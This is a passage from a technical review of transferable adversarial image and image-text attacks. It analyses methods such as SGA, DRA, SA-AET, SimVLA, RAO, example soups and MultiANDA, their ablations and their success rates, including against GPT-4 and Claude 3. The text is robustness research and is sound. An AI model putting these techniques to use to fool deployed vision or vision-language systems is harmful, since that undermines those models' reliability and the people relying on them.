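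The paper's own attack, SimVLA, does not use triangle sampling. It chooses which word to replace by the word's importance to the image rather than to the sentence, ignores the least relevant word while perturbing the image, and omits the final text stage. At 2/255, its success rate was 63.7% on TCL, 52.5% on CLIP-ViT and 56.7% on CLIP-CNN, and it took less time than SGA. Choosing the word by its importance to the sentence lowered success on CLIP-ViT to 41.6%. SimVLA also uses an optimiser that seeks flat maxima, but replacing it with ordinary projected gradient descent lowered success on CLIP-ViT by only 1.9 points. Choosing the replaced word better therefore improved transfer to CLIP-ViT far more than DRA's sampling had, even though the image still followed a single path.

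### Targets less like the surrogate

If DRA and SA-AET rely less on the surrogate, their advantage should be clearest on models that differ greatly from it. Gao et al. and Jia et al. tested large commercial models on 100 adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They asked the models to describe each image and counted an attack as successful if the description no longer ranked first against 100 unrelated texts. On GPT-4, SGA succeeded with 6 images, DRA with 16 and SA-AET with 18. On Claude 3, the numbers were 18, 22 and 24. DRA's improvement over SGA on GPT-4 is probably real, but SA-AET beat DRA by only two images on each model.

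*On Success and Simplicity* found the opposite order with altered image-text pairs at 2/255, when it asked each model whether the image and text matched. On GPT-5.5, SGA succeeded 41.0% of the time, DRA 19.6% and SA-AET 19.2%. SGA was also ahead on every other large model in that test, and on two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The image changes are so small that the replaced word probably decides most of these answers, and DRA and SA-AET choose that word by nearly the same rule. Their rule therefore transfers worse than SGA's to these models, although it had transferred better to ordinary CLIP.

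## Stronger transformations compared with a wider search

The SGA attack augments the current image only by resizing it and adding a little noise. DRA and SA-AET, which improve on SGA, are both based on the assumption that augmenting the current image further would help little, so better transfer needs gradients from elsewhere. In 2025 another group built SGA-BSR, a version of SGA with a much stronger transformation, block shuffle and rotation (BSR). It still takes every gradient at a transformed version of the current image.

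*A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* compares these attacks on 1,000 Flickr30K images, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. It also adds BSR to DRA and SA-AET. The table gives success rates in per cent for text retrieval at R@1, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Attack | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 89.67 | 39.14 | 42.66 |
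| DRA | 91.68 | 47.12 | 51.72 |
| SA-AET | 96.42 | 55.58 | 57.22 |
| SGA-BSR | 94.20 | 63.68 | 71.26 |
| DRA-BSR | 91.04 | 46.75 | 50.45 |
| SA-AET-BSR | 96.21 | 75.21 | 77.14 |

Shuffling raised SGA's success by 24.5 and 28.6 points on the two CLIP models, about three times DRA's gains and well above SA-AET's gains of 16.4 and 14.6 points. SA-AET beat SGA-BSR only on TCL, by 2.2 points.

Results were similar with the other surrogates. Each of the four models served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three, giving twelve pairings. SGA-BSR beat DRA in all twelve. It beat SA-AET in eight, seven of them by 8 to 14 points, and never lost by more than 2.3 points. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, SGA-BSR and SA-AET were about level.

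SA-AET's lead on TCL also appeared in the opposite direction, from TCL to ALBEF. These two models share an architecture, so a perturbation that depends on how one of them processes an image's layout probably works on the other too. Shuffling discourages that dependence, which would help less when the target processes layout in the same way. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the success rates are so close to 100% that no attack can lead by much.

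The SA-AET figures are identical to those that Jia and colleagues published, so they may have been copied rather than measured again. SGA scored 2.5 points higher on CLIP-ViT here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which gives an idea of how much such figures vary between papers. The leads of 8 points or more are much larger than that difference. The computation required is harder to judge, because the article does not give the number of shuffled copies per step.

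### Why shuffling helped SA-AET and not DRA

Adding BSR raised SA-AET's success on CLIP-ViT by 19.6 points but lowered DRA's by 0.4. The article does not explain the difference, and the obvious explanations fail. Interference between shuffling and sampling towards the clean image should hurt SA-AET more than DRA, because SA-AET's samples lie much closer to the clean image. DRA's samples are so near the current image that DRA-BSR should behave much like SGA-BSR. SA-AET and DRA both pick one sampled point before computing the gradients that move the image, and they choose the final words by nearly the same rule. Unlike DRA, SA-AET projects the embeddings, but SGA-BSR does well without this step.

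The cause may be that the shuffling affects only the gradients DRA uses to choose among its sampled points, not those that move the image. It could then change which point DRA picks but little else, and DRA-BSR would perform almost exactly like DRA. The two do score within 1.3 points of each other on all three targets, in both text and image retrieval. Until someone checks which gradients the shuffling affects, the DRA-BSR result is poor evidence that sampling and shuffling conflict.

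SA-AET-BSR is more informative, because its lead of 11.5 points over SGA-BSR on CLIP-ViT suggests that sampling towards the clean image still helps when the augmentation is strong. Part of that lead comes from the text attack, however, as the results for the paper's own attack, 2S-GDA, show. 2S-GDA keeps the image attack of SGA-BSR but changes the text attack. It draws replacement words from a synonym dictionary as well as a language model, tries replacing each of the three most influential words in a caption before choosing one, and drops SGA's final text stage. 2S-GDA reached 74.85% on CLIP-ViT.

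In the paper's ablation, restoring the final text stage lowered success by 9.8 points, while leaving out either of the other changes lowered it by about 3. With SA-AET in place of SGA, restoring the stage lowered success by only 0.7 points, and with DRA it raised success by 0.9. SA-AET and DRA also take the clean image into account when choosing the final words, which probably makes their final stage less harmful. In SGA, the final stage moved the adversarial examples back towards the originals, reducing their average distance in the model's feature space from 17.64 to 14.82.

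When both attacks drop the final stage and use the same new text attack, SA-AET's lead with shuffling falls from 11.5 points to 6.1 on CLIP-ViT, and from 5.9 to 4.6 on CLIP-CNN. The remaining lead is the best evidence in this comparison that sampling away from the current image helps. However, some of that lead must come from SA-AET's projection, and the ablation does not separate the two effects.

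### Mixing the gradients of one run

DRA and SA-AET change where the attacker takes gradients. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* introduces RAO, an attack that aims to widen the choice of directions. RAO stores the gradient from every point on the path and combines the stored gradients at random to try to leave a poor path. Let g₀, g₁, … be the gradients at δ₀, δ₁, …. Step k goes as follows.

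1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation δₖ₋₁ and add it to the store.
2. Draw ten sets of random weights, five from a uniform distribution and five from a normal one, and rescale each set so that it adds up to 1. Each set gives a candidate direction ĝ = μ₁g₀ + μ₂g₁ + … + μₖgₖ₋₁.
3. Move a short way in each candidate direction, to δₖ₋₁ + λĝ. Keep the new point if the loss there is higher than the loss on the unperturbed image.
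4. Compute a gradient at the current perturbation and at every point kept, turn each into a sign step, and add all the steps together:

δₖ = Clip( δₖ₋₁ + α · Σ sign(∇J(δ̃)) ), where δ̃ runs over the current perturbation and the points kept

The budget is 2/255, and λ and α are both 0.5/255.

The uniform weights only blend the stored gradients. Normal weights can be negative, so a candidate may also point away from an earlier gradient. In either case, every direction comes from the gradients of a single run. Momentum adds up the same gradients with fixed weights, while RAO tries ten random sets of weights. At the first step, only one gradient is stored, so all ten candidates are the same. At the last of the ten steps, the candidates span at most nine dimensions of CLIP's 150,528-dimensional input space.

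The filter in step 3 is very lenient because it compares each candidate with the unperturbed image. After a few steps, the current perturbation has raised the loss far above its starting value, so a candidate can undo much of that gain and still pass. The attacker also applies the filter to the average loss of a batch of 16 images, so a candidate can pass even if it is bad for several of them. Comparing each candidate with the current perturbation would show whether the new direction was an improvement.

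Adding the sign steps together makes the whole step much larger. If all ten candidates pass and all the signs agree, a pixel value moves by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. Its entire allowed range, from −2 to 2, is only 4 wide, so one step can take it from one limit to the other. RAO therefore probably leaves more pixel values at their limits than an ordinary attack with the same α, which can improve transfer by itself. Each step also takes up to eleven gradient evaluations and ten forward passes, where the same attack without the search needs one gradient evaluation. (An attack that averages over several transformed copies multiplies both numbers.)

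It is also unclear how far the search goes. In the published formula, λ multiplies the raw gradients, not their signs. For a candidate to shift a pixel value by even 0.5/255, the slope for that value would have to be 1, meaning that taking a single colour value from black to full brightness would change the loss by about 1. Slopes are normally far smaller because an image has so many values. Unless the code rescales the mixtures, most of the points kept are almost identical to the current perturbation. Their gradients would then differ mainly because each one uses new random crops, shifts and noise, and the search would amount to extra augmentation with a larger step.

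### Two points from the search, six from augmentation

The paper's ablation includes a test of the image attack alone, with the captions unchanged. The surrogate was CLIP-ViT and the target was TCL. The augmentation was random cropping, noise, shifting by up to 15% of the image's width or height, and two kinds of shrinking. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Image attack | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
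|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.91 | 18.71 |
| Without the direction search | 11.59 | 16.60 |
| Without the direction search or augmentation | 5.27 | 9.12 |

The direction search added 2.3 and 2.1 points, while augmentation added 6.3 and 7.5 and more than doubled the success rate in text retrieval. The gain from the search is small but probably not due to chance, since image retrieval uses about 5,000 captions. But it was measured on only one pair of models, and the ablation does not control for the extra gradients or the larger step. A fair control would leave out the search, average the gradient over eleven random draws, and allow a step of the same size. Running the search without augmentation would also show whether it has any effect when there are no random transformations to sample.

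The words contributed more than either. Changing only the captions succeeded 20.13% of the time in text retrieval, and attacking both captions and images succeeded 33.83% of the time. RAO's overall results therefore say little about its search. Averaged over both kinds of retrieval and the three targets, RAO beat the best of eight earlier attacks by 4.8 to 8.3 points, depending on the surrogate. (Its success rates from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, 83.52% and 84.67%, match to the last digit those that the 2S-GDA paper gives for SGA-BSR at four times the budget. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

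Image captioning again tests the image attack alone. On images made with ALBEF, BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.0 to 104.6 under RAO, 104.3 under SADCA and 104.6 under HQA-VLAttack. The latter two attacks push the image towards captions that don't belong to it. RAO was slightly ahead on three of the paper's five captioning scores, but it no longer had the clear advantage it had in retrieval.

### Interactions between pixels

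The RAO paper also argues from theory that its search improves transfer, using the interactions between pixels that Jia and colleagues had used to support their triangle. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, took the idea from game theory. They treat the changes to individual pixels as players who cooperate to fool the surrogate. Let v(S) be the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct class when the attacker makes only the changes in the set S. The interaction between two changes i and j is a weighted average, over all sets S of other changes, of

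v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For example, if i and j each raise the lead by 1 alone but by 5 together, this expression equals 3. Wang, Ren and colleagues suspect that strong cooperation between pixels is a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attack with many steps produces stronger interactions on average than a single step of comparable size.

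Their experiments support a link with transfer. On ResNet-34, the average interaction was 0.42 for an ordinary iterative attack and 0.10 for one that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They also added a penalty on interactions to the attack. For images made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4, this raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0%. When they attacked three surrogates at once, the penalty lowered success on one of them, ResNet-152, from 99.9% to 94.1% but raised it on Inception-v3 from 67.6% to 80.6%. Diverse inputs had produced the same kind of trade-off when Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once.

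In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) go further and call weaker interactions the essential reason for better transfer. Their twelve methods include momentum, averaging over noise and reverse adversarial perturbation. The proofs do not cover random resizing or shifting, because diverse inputs and the translation-invariant method are not among the twelve, though the paper lists them as earlier attacks.

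Interactions also depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. For small perturbations, the interaction between i and j is roughly δᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · δⱼ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the clean image, so doubling the perturbation makes the interaction about four times as large. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore compare only perturbations of similar size, and they had to modify the momentum attack to include it.

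*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization* states that RAO produces weaker interactions than an ordinary attack with many steps. The proof replaces RAO with a simpler procedure that takes each gradient at the average of all the perturbations so far. If g is the gradient at the clean image, the perturbations after k steps are approximately

ordinary attack: k · αg + ½k(k − 1) · α²Hg

procedure in the proof: k · αg + ¼k(k − 1) · α²Hg

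The average of the past perturbations lies about halfway back to the clean image, which makes the second term smaller and the average interaction weaker. RAO itself, however, takes its gradients at the current perturbation and at points slightly beyond it. The proof also leaves out the random weights, the filter, the summing of several updates, the sign function and clipping, which make up most of the algorithm.

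The same approximation gives the opposite result when applied to RAO's actual points. Suppose all ten candidates pass from the second step onwards, λ equals α as in the experiments, and the attacker averages the eleven updates to keep the size comparable. The coefficient of α²Hg is then ½k(k − 1) + (10/11)(k − 1). After ten steps it is about 53, compared with 45 for the ordinary attack and 22.5 for the procedure in the proof. On this calculation, RAO's interactions are slightly stronger than an ordinary attack's, so the theory gives no reason to expect RAO's search to improve transfer.

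### Fewer stages and a better choice of words

SimVLA, the attack from *On Success and Simplicity*, drops the final text stage and uses the image to choose which word to replace. Earlier attacks hide each word in turn and pick the one whose absence most changes the caption's embedding. SimVLA instead compares each shortened caption with the image and picks the word whose absence leaves the caption furthest from the image.

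At each step of the image attack, SimVLA's flat-maximum optimiser adds noise to four copies of the image, shifts each copy using the difference between two earlier gradients, and averages the resulting gradients into a momentum term. The paper tested SimVLA with and without this optimiser, so its effect can be separated from that of the pipeline changes. The table gives the attack success rate on text retrieval in per cent, with ALBEF as the source model and a perturbation budget of 2/255. The three middle rows each undo one more change in the version without the optimiser.

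| Version | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 56.69 | 63.65 |
| Without the flat-maximum optimiser | 50.67 | 55.09 | 59.43 |
| Also with the old choice of word | 41.23 | 49.57 | 55.74 |
| Also with irrelevant words kept in the image attack | 50.55 | 55.83 | 58.48 |
| Also with the final text stage restored | 45.28 | 51.17 | 59.33 |
| SA-AET with the same optimiser | 38.16 | 46.50 | 55.95 |

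The optimiser contributed 4.2 points on TCL and less than 2 on the CLIP models. Adding it to three other attacks, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, changed their success by between −1.2 and +2.0 points, and some of those changes could be due to chance because the tests used a single random seed. SimVLA without the optimiser still beat SA-AET with it on every target.

The new choice of word added 9.4 points on CLIP-ViT, and leaving out the final text stage added 5.4. On TCL, the final stage made practically no difference, and the optimiser contributed slightly more than the choice of word. Among these models, how the attacker optimises the image therefore seems to matter most when the target resembles the surrogate. Ignoring irrelevant words had almost no effect.

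Other results in the paper show how much the attack's success depends on the text. Attacking the image before the caption, instead of after, lowered success on CLIP-ViT from 52.5% to 41.6%. Replacing two words per caption instead of one raised success to 69.3%, while quadrupling the image budget raised it only to 63.3%.

Without altered captions, SimVLA's advantage largely disappears. In the RAO paper's captioning test, where a lower score means a stronger attack, SimVLA reduced BLIP's CIDEr score to 114.0, compared with 115.5 for SGA, 111.3 for DRA and 107.7 for SA-AET. SimVLA is therefore a strong attack on image-text pairs but a fairly weak one on images alone. A larger image budget should make the image perturbation matter more, and SimVLA's lead over SA-AET on CLIP-ViT does shrink as the budget grows, from 14.7 points at 2/255 to 8.1 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 16/255. SimVLA's success in retrieval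 is not evidence that a simple path finds better image perturbations than SA-AET's sampling.

SimVLA can be compared with the attacks that use shuffling at a budget of 8/255, although the figures come from different papers. On CLIP-ViT, SimVLA succeeded 63.3% of the time and SGA-BSR 63.7%, even though SGA-BSR keeps the old word choice and the harmful final stage. Plain SGA scored 42.9% in the SimVLA paper and 39.1% in the 2S-GDA paper, so an easier test does not explain SGA-BSR's result. 2S-GDA, which combines shuffling with a better text attack and no final stage, reached 74.9%. The gains from stronger augmentation and better word choice seem to add up, and 2S-GDA gets both with a single path for each image.

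## Combining several separate runs

The most direct way to avoid relying on one optimisation path is to follow several. The attacker runs the whole attack more than once, from different starting points or with different random transformations. This produces several perturbations for the same image, but the attacker can send only one image to the target.

An attacker with access to the target model's internals keeps the run with the highest loss, which is the usual purpose of random restarts. In a transfer attack, that rule can pick the wrong image, as in the one-dimensional example with two starting points. Averaging the perturbations from the separate runs avoids having to pick one.

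### Averaging finished examples

Researchers who develop an attack run it many times, to tune its settings or to check that its results are stable, and keep only the best images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Example Soups*, averaged the leftovers instead. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks. If δ⁽¹⁾, …, δ⁽ᵐ⁾ are the perturbations from m runs, the soup is

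δ̄ = (δ⁽¹⁾ + … + δ⁽ᵐ⁾) / m

The average stays within the budget, because the average of m numbers between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε. Here is an invented example with three pixel values, four runs and ε = 16.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +16 | +16 | −16 |
| Run 2 | +16 | −16 | +16 |
| Run 3 | +16 | +16 | +16 |
| Run 4 | +16 | −16 | +16 |
| Average | +16 | 0 | +8 |

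The first value is the same in all four runs, so it keeps its full size. The second is positive in two runs and negative in the other two, so it cancels out. The third has the same sign in three runs and the opposite sign in one, so it shrinks by half.

The soup beats a typical run only if the target's loss is higher between the runs than at them, so cancelling alone is not enough to make the attack stronger. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the soup's loss would equal the average of the four runs' losses. Suppose instead that the target's loss is δ₁ − δ₂²/32, so that any large change to the second value weakens the attack. Each run then has a loss of 16 − 8 = 8, and the soup has a loss of 16.

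### Ten runs against one

Yang and colleagues tested ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The ten targets were four adversarially trained networks, five other defences and the transformer Swin. One version of the soup combined ten examples made with slightly different settings. For diverse inputs (DIM), for instance, the enlargement factor ranged only from 1.132 to 1.150. The other version combined examples from ten runs with the same settings. The two versions scored about the same, so the table gives only the second. The surrogate is Inception-v3 (Inc-v3), and success is averaged over the ten targets.

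| Attack | One run (%) | Average of ten runs (%) | Gain (points) | Estimated overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 18.3 | 21.4 | 3.1 | 0.78 |
| SIM | 32.1 | 37.3 | 5.2 | 0.76 |
| Admix | 36.9 | 47.1 | 10.2 | 0.46 |
| PGN | 54.5 | 61.9 | 7.4 | 0.41 |
| SSM | 46.0 | 56.3 | 10.3 | 0.37 |
| DIM | 25.7 | 36.9 | 11.2 | 0.22 |

The last column is an estimate from the paper's measurements of image quality. Averaging makes the perturbation smaller, by an amount that depends on how far the runs agree. If m perturbations have the same mean square v and an average cosine similarity of c, their average has mean square

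v · (1 + (m − 1)c) / m

For DIM, the typical size of the perturbation (its root mean square) fell from about 11.5 to 6.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, which gives c ≈ 0.22. Averaging over images makes the estimate rough, but attacks clearly tend to gain more when their runs overlap less. The four attacks left out of the table fit this pattern too.

The DIM soup succeeds more often with a perturbation a little over half the size, so a larger total perturbation cannot explain its gain. Larger perturbations may, however, explain part of the gain from momentum and larger steps.

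The gains from averaging depend heavily on the target. With DIM, averaging raised success against the denoising defence HGD from 16.0% to 39.4%. It added 11.4 to 16.5 points on the four adversarially trained networks, but only 3.5 on Swin. With PGN, it lowered success on Swin from 62.3% to 58.2%. Denoising may remove much of what differs between runs, so a perturbation made mostly of what they share would survive it better. On Swin, the harm from a smaller perturbation may offset the benefit of cancelling those differences.

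When Yang and colleagues varied the number of runs from one to twenty, using DIM, success rose gradually and almost stopped rising after ten. The estimated overlap suggests that this is because averaging ten runs already cancels most of the run-specific parts of the perturbations. Those parts make up about 78% of the mean square of a single perturbation, 26% for the average of ten and 15% for the average of twenty.

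Averaging the images from separate runs achieved far more than choosing the best run would have. For an attack that averages gradients over random neighbours of the image, ten settings gave average success rates between 37.5% and 38.6% on the four adversarially trained networks. The plain average of the ten resulting images reached 42.9%. Giving more weight to the images that did best on a spare network raised this only to 44.0%.

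Combining the images from just two runs can improve transfer. MI-FGSM and a close variant, each using four surrogates, averaged 35.9% and 36.3% separately, and taking the mean of their images raised the result to 44.0%.

### Where the differences come from

Repeated runs can help only if they differ. DIM's runs diverge immediately because it resizes images at random. MI-FGSM has no random part, and Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between its runs to changes between software libraries and to graphics processors not always adding numbers in the same order. The sign function can magnify these errors. If a slope is almost zero, a rounding error can flip its sign, so the pixel value moves by 1.6 in the opposite direction and every later gradient is computed from a slightly different image.

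The benefit of extra runs depends largely on augmentation. Ten averaged runs of MI-FGSM did worse than a single run with random resizing (21.4% against 25.7%), despite using ten times as many gradient evaluations.

Yang and colleagues also link diversity to the size of the gain, but they measure diversity by how much the success rate varies from run to run. This is a weak measure because two runs could have identical success rates, each fooling 30% of the images, with no image in common. They do not report the share of images that at least one of the ten runs fools, which would better show whether separate paths find different weaknesses.

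### A distribution of gradients along one path

Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, argue that searching for one best perturbation explores too little of the space of possible perturbations. Their attack, ANDA, fits a normal distribution to the gradients along a single path. Another version, MultiANDA, is designed from the start to combine several such paths.

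At each step, ANDA computes gradients at n = 25 shifted copies of the current image, arranged on a fixed five-by-five grid, with shifts of up to about 15% of the image's width. It keeps the average of all the gradients so far and takes a sign step along it:

ḡₜ₊₁ = [ t · n · ḡₜ + Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(Rᵢ(x + δₜ), y) ] / [ (t + 1) · n ]

δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + α · sign(ḡₜ₊₁) )

Apart from the missing normalisation, this is MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1 and 25 copies per step. ANDA also records each gradient's deviation from the average and estimates a covariance matrix Σ from these deviations. After the ninth step, the attacker can draw any number of gradients g̃ from the normal distribution with mean ḡ₁₀ and covariance Σ. Each draw gives one adversarial image, with α · sign(g̃) as its last step.

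This distribution is narrower than it sounds. All the sampled images share the first nine steps, so any two of them differ by at most 3.2 at any pixel value. Ten steps supply only 250 gradients, so the fitted distribution varies in at most 250 directions, out of 268,203 for Inception-v3. Moreover, the main success rates come from the version that takes the last step along ḡ₁₀ itself, which does not use the covariance at all. (The evidence that the gradients follow a normal distribution is also thin. It consists of two-dimensional plots for three images, made with a method, t-SNE, that does not preserve the shape of a distribution.)

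MultiANDA runs ANDA K = 5 times, each time adding different random noise of at most 0.5 out of 255 to the starting image. It then averages the five perturbations after nine steps, averages the five mean gradients, and takes one last step together:

δ = Clip( (1/K) · Σₖ δ₉⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( (1/K) · Σₖ ḡ₁₀⁽ᵏ⁾ ) )

Up to that last step, this is a soup of five runs.

### One run and five runs side by side

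The comparison between ANDA and MultiANDA comes close to a controlled test of the single-path claim, because the surrogate, the transformations, the number of steps and the copies per run all stay the same. Fang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from their individual results, on six other ordinary networks and seven defences. In the rows marked "combined", they replaced the shifts with a mixture of the transformations in SIM, DIM and TIM. (IncRes-v2 is Inception-ResNet-v2.)

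| Surrogate | Augmentation | Ordinary, one run | Ordinary, five runs | Defences, one run | Defences, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | Shifts | 78.0 | 80.7 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| IncRes-v2 | Shifts | 86.7 | 88.2 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Shifts | 95.2 | 95.8 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| VGG-19 | Shifts | 66.1 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Inc-v3 | Combined | 89.9 | 89.9 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| IncRes-v2 | Combined | 93.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
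| ResNet-50 | Combined | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| VGG-19 | Combined | 79.9 | 80.6 | 48.5 | 51.7 |

With shifts alone, five runs beat one in all 24 pairings of a surrogate with an ordinary target, but the average gain was 0.6 to 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 to 8.2 against the defences. As in the soups, one of the largest gains was against HGD, where success rose from 36.5% to 52.8% for images made on Inc-v3. Success against randomised smoothing, however, fell slightly with all four surrogates. If averaging makes the perturbation smaller, the noise in this defence may mask it more easily.

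Better augmentation removed most of the advantage of combining runs. With the combined transformations, four extra runs added at most 0.7 points on ordinary networks and 1.1 to 3.5 points against the defences. With Inc-v3 as the source model and only shifts as augmentation, four extra runs added 8.2 points against the defences, while changing the augmentation added 39.2 points to a single run. Fang and colleagues don't give the number of gradients that the combined version needs, so some of that larger gain may come from extra computation.

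It is unclear whether MultiANDA's five runs reach different maxima. Every step of every run uses the same shifts, so the runs differ only in their starting noise, which is less than a third of one attack step. But Jiang and Chen found that very small noise can change the direction of an ordinary network's gradient, so the paths could soon diverge. Fang and colleagues plotted paths for ANDA and two older attacks, but did not measure how far apart the five runs end.

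### If the maxima are separate, why does averaging work?

The average of two separate peaks should normally lie in the valley between them. In the one-dimensional example, the midpoint between the end points has a surrogate loss of about 0.28, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 at the ends. Soups average the results of separate runs, so they should fail if the runs ended on isolated peaks. They succeed, so either the runs end on the same peak or there is no deep valley between them.

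Yang and colleagues favour the view that the runs lie in a single "error basin", the term that research on model soups uses for one connected region of good solutions. Their evidence is that ten runs of MI-FGSM have nearly the same success rates and losses on four targets, with the loss on one target ranging only from 1.10 to 1.13. But separate regions can have similar losses, so that similarity does not show that the runs lie in the same one.

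The estimated overlaps show that the runs end far apart, at least for DIM. Two perturbations of equal length with a cosine of 0.22 are √(2 − 2 × 0.22) ≈ 1.25 times that length apart, so the runs typically end farther from one another than from the clean image, and any region they share must be large.

A more direct test appeared in May 2026. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, searched for paths between separately found perturbations along which every point still fools the model. They ran projected gradient descent twice on the same image, from two random starts, to get δ₁ and δ₂. They then joined these with a curve whose shape depends on a third perturbation, δ_c:

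B(s) = (1 − s)² · δ₁ + 2s(1 − s) · δ_c + s² · δ₂, with s from 0 to 1

They started with δ_c halfway between the two ends and adjusted it to keep the loss high along the whole curve. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a budget of 4/255, all 50 points they checked on each curve fooled the model, for all 25 images. Every point they checked on a straight line between the two ends also fooled the model. This second result is more useful for soups, because the midpoint of the line is the average of the two runs.

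The curve was needed only when the two perturbations came from different images and had to work on both. In that case, points on the straight line succeeded on both images about a third of the time, compared with 99% for points on the curve.

This supports the idea that separate runs end at different points of one wide region, so averaging them moves towards its middle. That would also explain why soups resemble methods that look for flat maxima. But the evidence is limited, as the 25 images were all of Egyptian cats. An image can also stay misclassified while its loss drops a good deal, so the line may still cross a shallow valley in the loss. And Kim and colleagues assumed that their two runs had reached different local maxima without checking whether either had reached one.

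Kim and colleagues also report that points on the curve transfer better than its ends, but by this they mean transfer to other images with the same model. When perturbations made for one CIFAR-10 image were applied to new images, the ends fooled the network on 20.3% of them, while at least one of 50 points on the curve fooled it on 34.7%. A typical single point succeeded about 25.4% of the time, still better than the ends, but shaping the curve took up to 600 more gradient evaluations. They did not test whether the middle of the curve also works better on other models.

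If this explanation is right, extra runs help even though no single run is stuck on a poor, isolated peak. Each run produces a perturbation with its own parts that don't affect the target model, or affect it in the wrong way, and averaging removes some of them. This is more consistent with the claim that a single path overfits than with the claim that it gets trapped.

### More copies, fresh draws or more runs

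An attacker with spare gradient evaluations can use more transformed copies at each step, draw different copies at different steps, or start another run. Experiments on repeated runs tend not to separate the effects of these choices. A second DIM run uses new random resizings as well as a new path, while a second ANDA run reuses the same 25 shifts.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the first two for attacks that use several surrogate models. Within-step diversity ("within-iteration" in the paper) depends on how many different models are used at one step, and across-step diversity on how many are used over the whole run. Only within-step diversity adds computation to each step. The paper's selective ensemble attack therefore draws four models at random from a pool of twenty at every step, and in ten steps it uses about eighteen of them on average.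 The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on eight targets.

| Base attack | Same 4 models throughout | 4 drawn afresh at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| DIM | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| SSM | 92.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| PGN | 92.9 | 95.9 | 97.6 |

The results in the last column took five times as much computation as those in the other two. Fresh draws gave about three-quarters of the improvement for MI-FGSM and between 40% and 65% for the others, with no extra gradients. Some of this may be due to better models in the larger pool. A smaller test avoids that problem by making four models available in both cases. Attacks using a random three at each step succeeded 35.1% of the time, and attacks using all four succeeded 35.2% of the time.

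A single optimisation path can include all of this variety. But different models do not share weights, so the result may not hold for transformed copies of an image on one surrogate. In the closest parallel, Yun and colleagues found that drawing 30 of their 165 copies worked about as well as using them all. If fresh draws along one path provide most of the useful variety, a second run has less to add. MultiANDA can't test this because it never draws fresh copies. A version of ANDA that moved its grid of shifts at random before each step would need no extra computation and would be a better single-run baseline.

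### The missing comparison at equal cost

None of these experiments compares several runs with a single run that uses more copies and the same total number of gradient evaluations. Yang and colleagues compare ten DIM runs, which take 100 evaluations, with one run that takes 10. (Their soups are "free" only if the runs were already made for another purpose.) MultiANDA takes 1,250 evaluations and ANDA takes 250. A fair comparison for MultiANDA would be one run with 125 copies per step, but Fang and colleagues tried at most 49. Success was generally still rising at 49 copies, as it was when they added more runs.

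In the soups paper, one run of Admix with 150 gradient evaluations had the same average success, 36.9%, as ten averaged runs of DIM with 100. One run of SSM with 200 reached 46.0%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, using several resized copies per step instead of one raised average success by 18.5 points within a single run, compared with the 11.2 points gained from ten runs of DIM. These comparisons are inconclusive because the transformations or the targets differ as well as the number of runs.

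Wan, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, studied the effect of flipping a finished adversarial image along its diagonal. Their baselines were MultiANDA and several single-run attacks, run on the same images and targets without the flip. The table gives averages of their results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The numbers of gradient evaluations are calculated from the settings, assuming the default five runs for MultiANDA.

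| Attack | Runs | Gradient evaluations | Three ordinary targets (%) | Three adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 10 | 58.1 | 22.7 |
| BSR | 1 | 200 | 90.2 | 41.7 |
| PGN | 1 | 400 | 84.8 | 51.1 |
| MultiANDA | 5 | 1,250 | 82.3 | 42.4 |

A single run of PGN beat MultiANDA on both groups of targets with about a third as many gradient evaluations. BSR, with less than a sixth as many as MultiANDA, beat it by 7.9 points on the ordinary networks and about equalled it on the adversarially trained ones. MultiANDA scored about six points lower on the adversarially trained targets here than the 48.5% it scored in the experiments of Fang and colleagues. That higher score would put it ahead of BSR on those targets, but still behind PGN.
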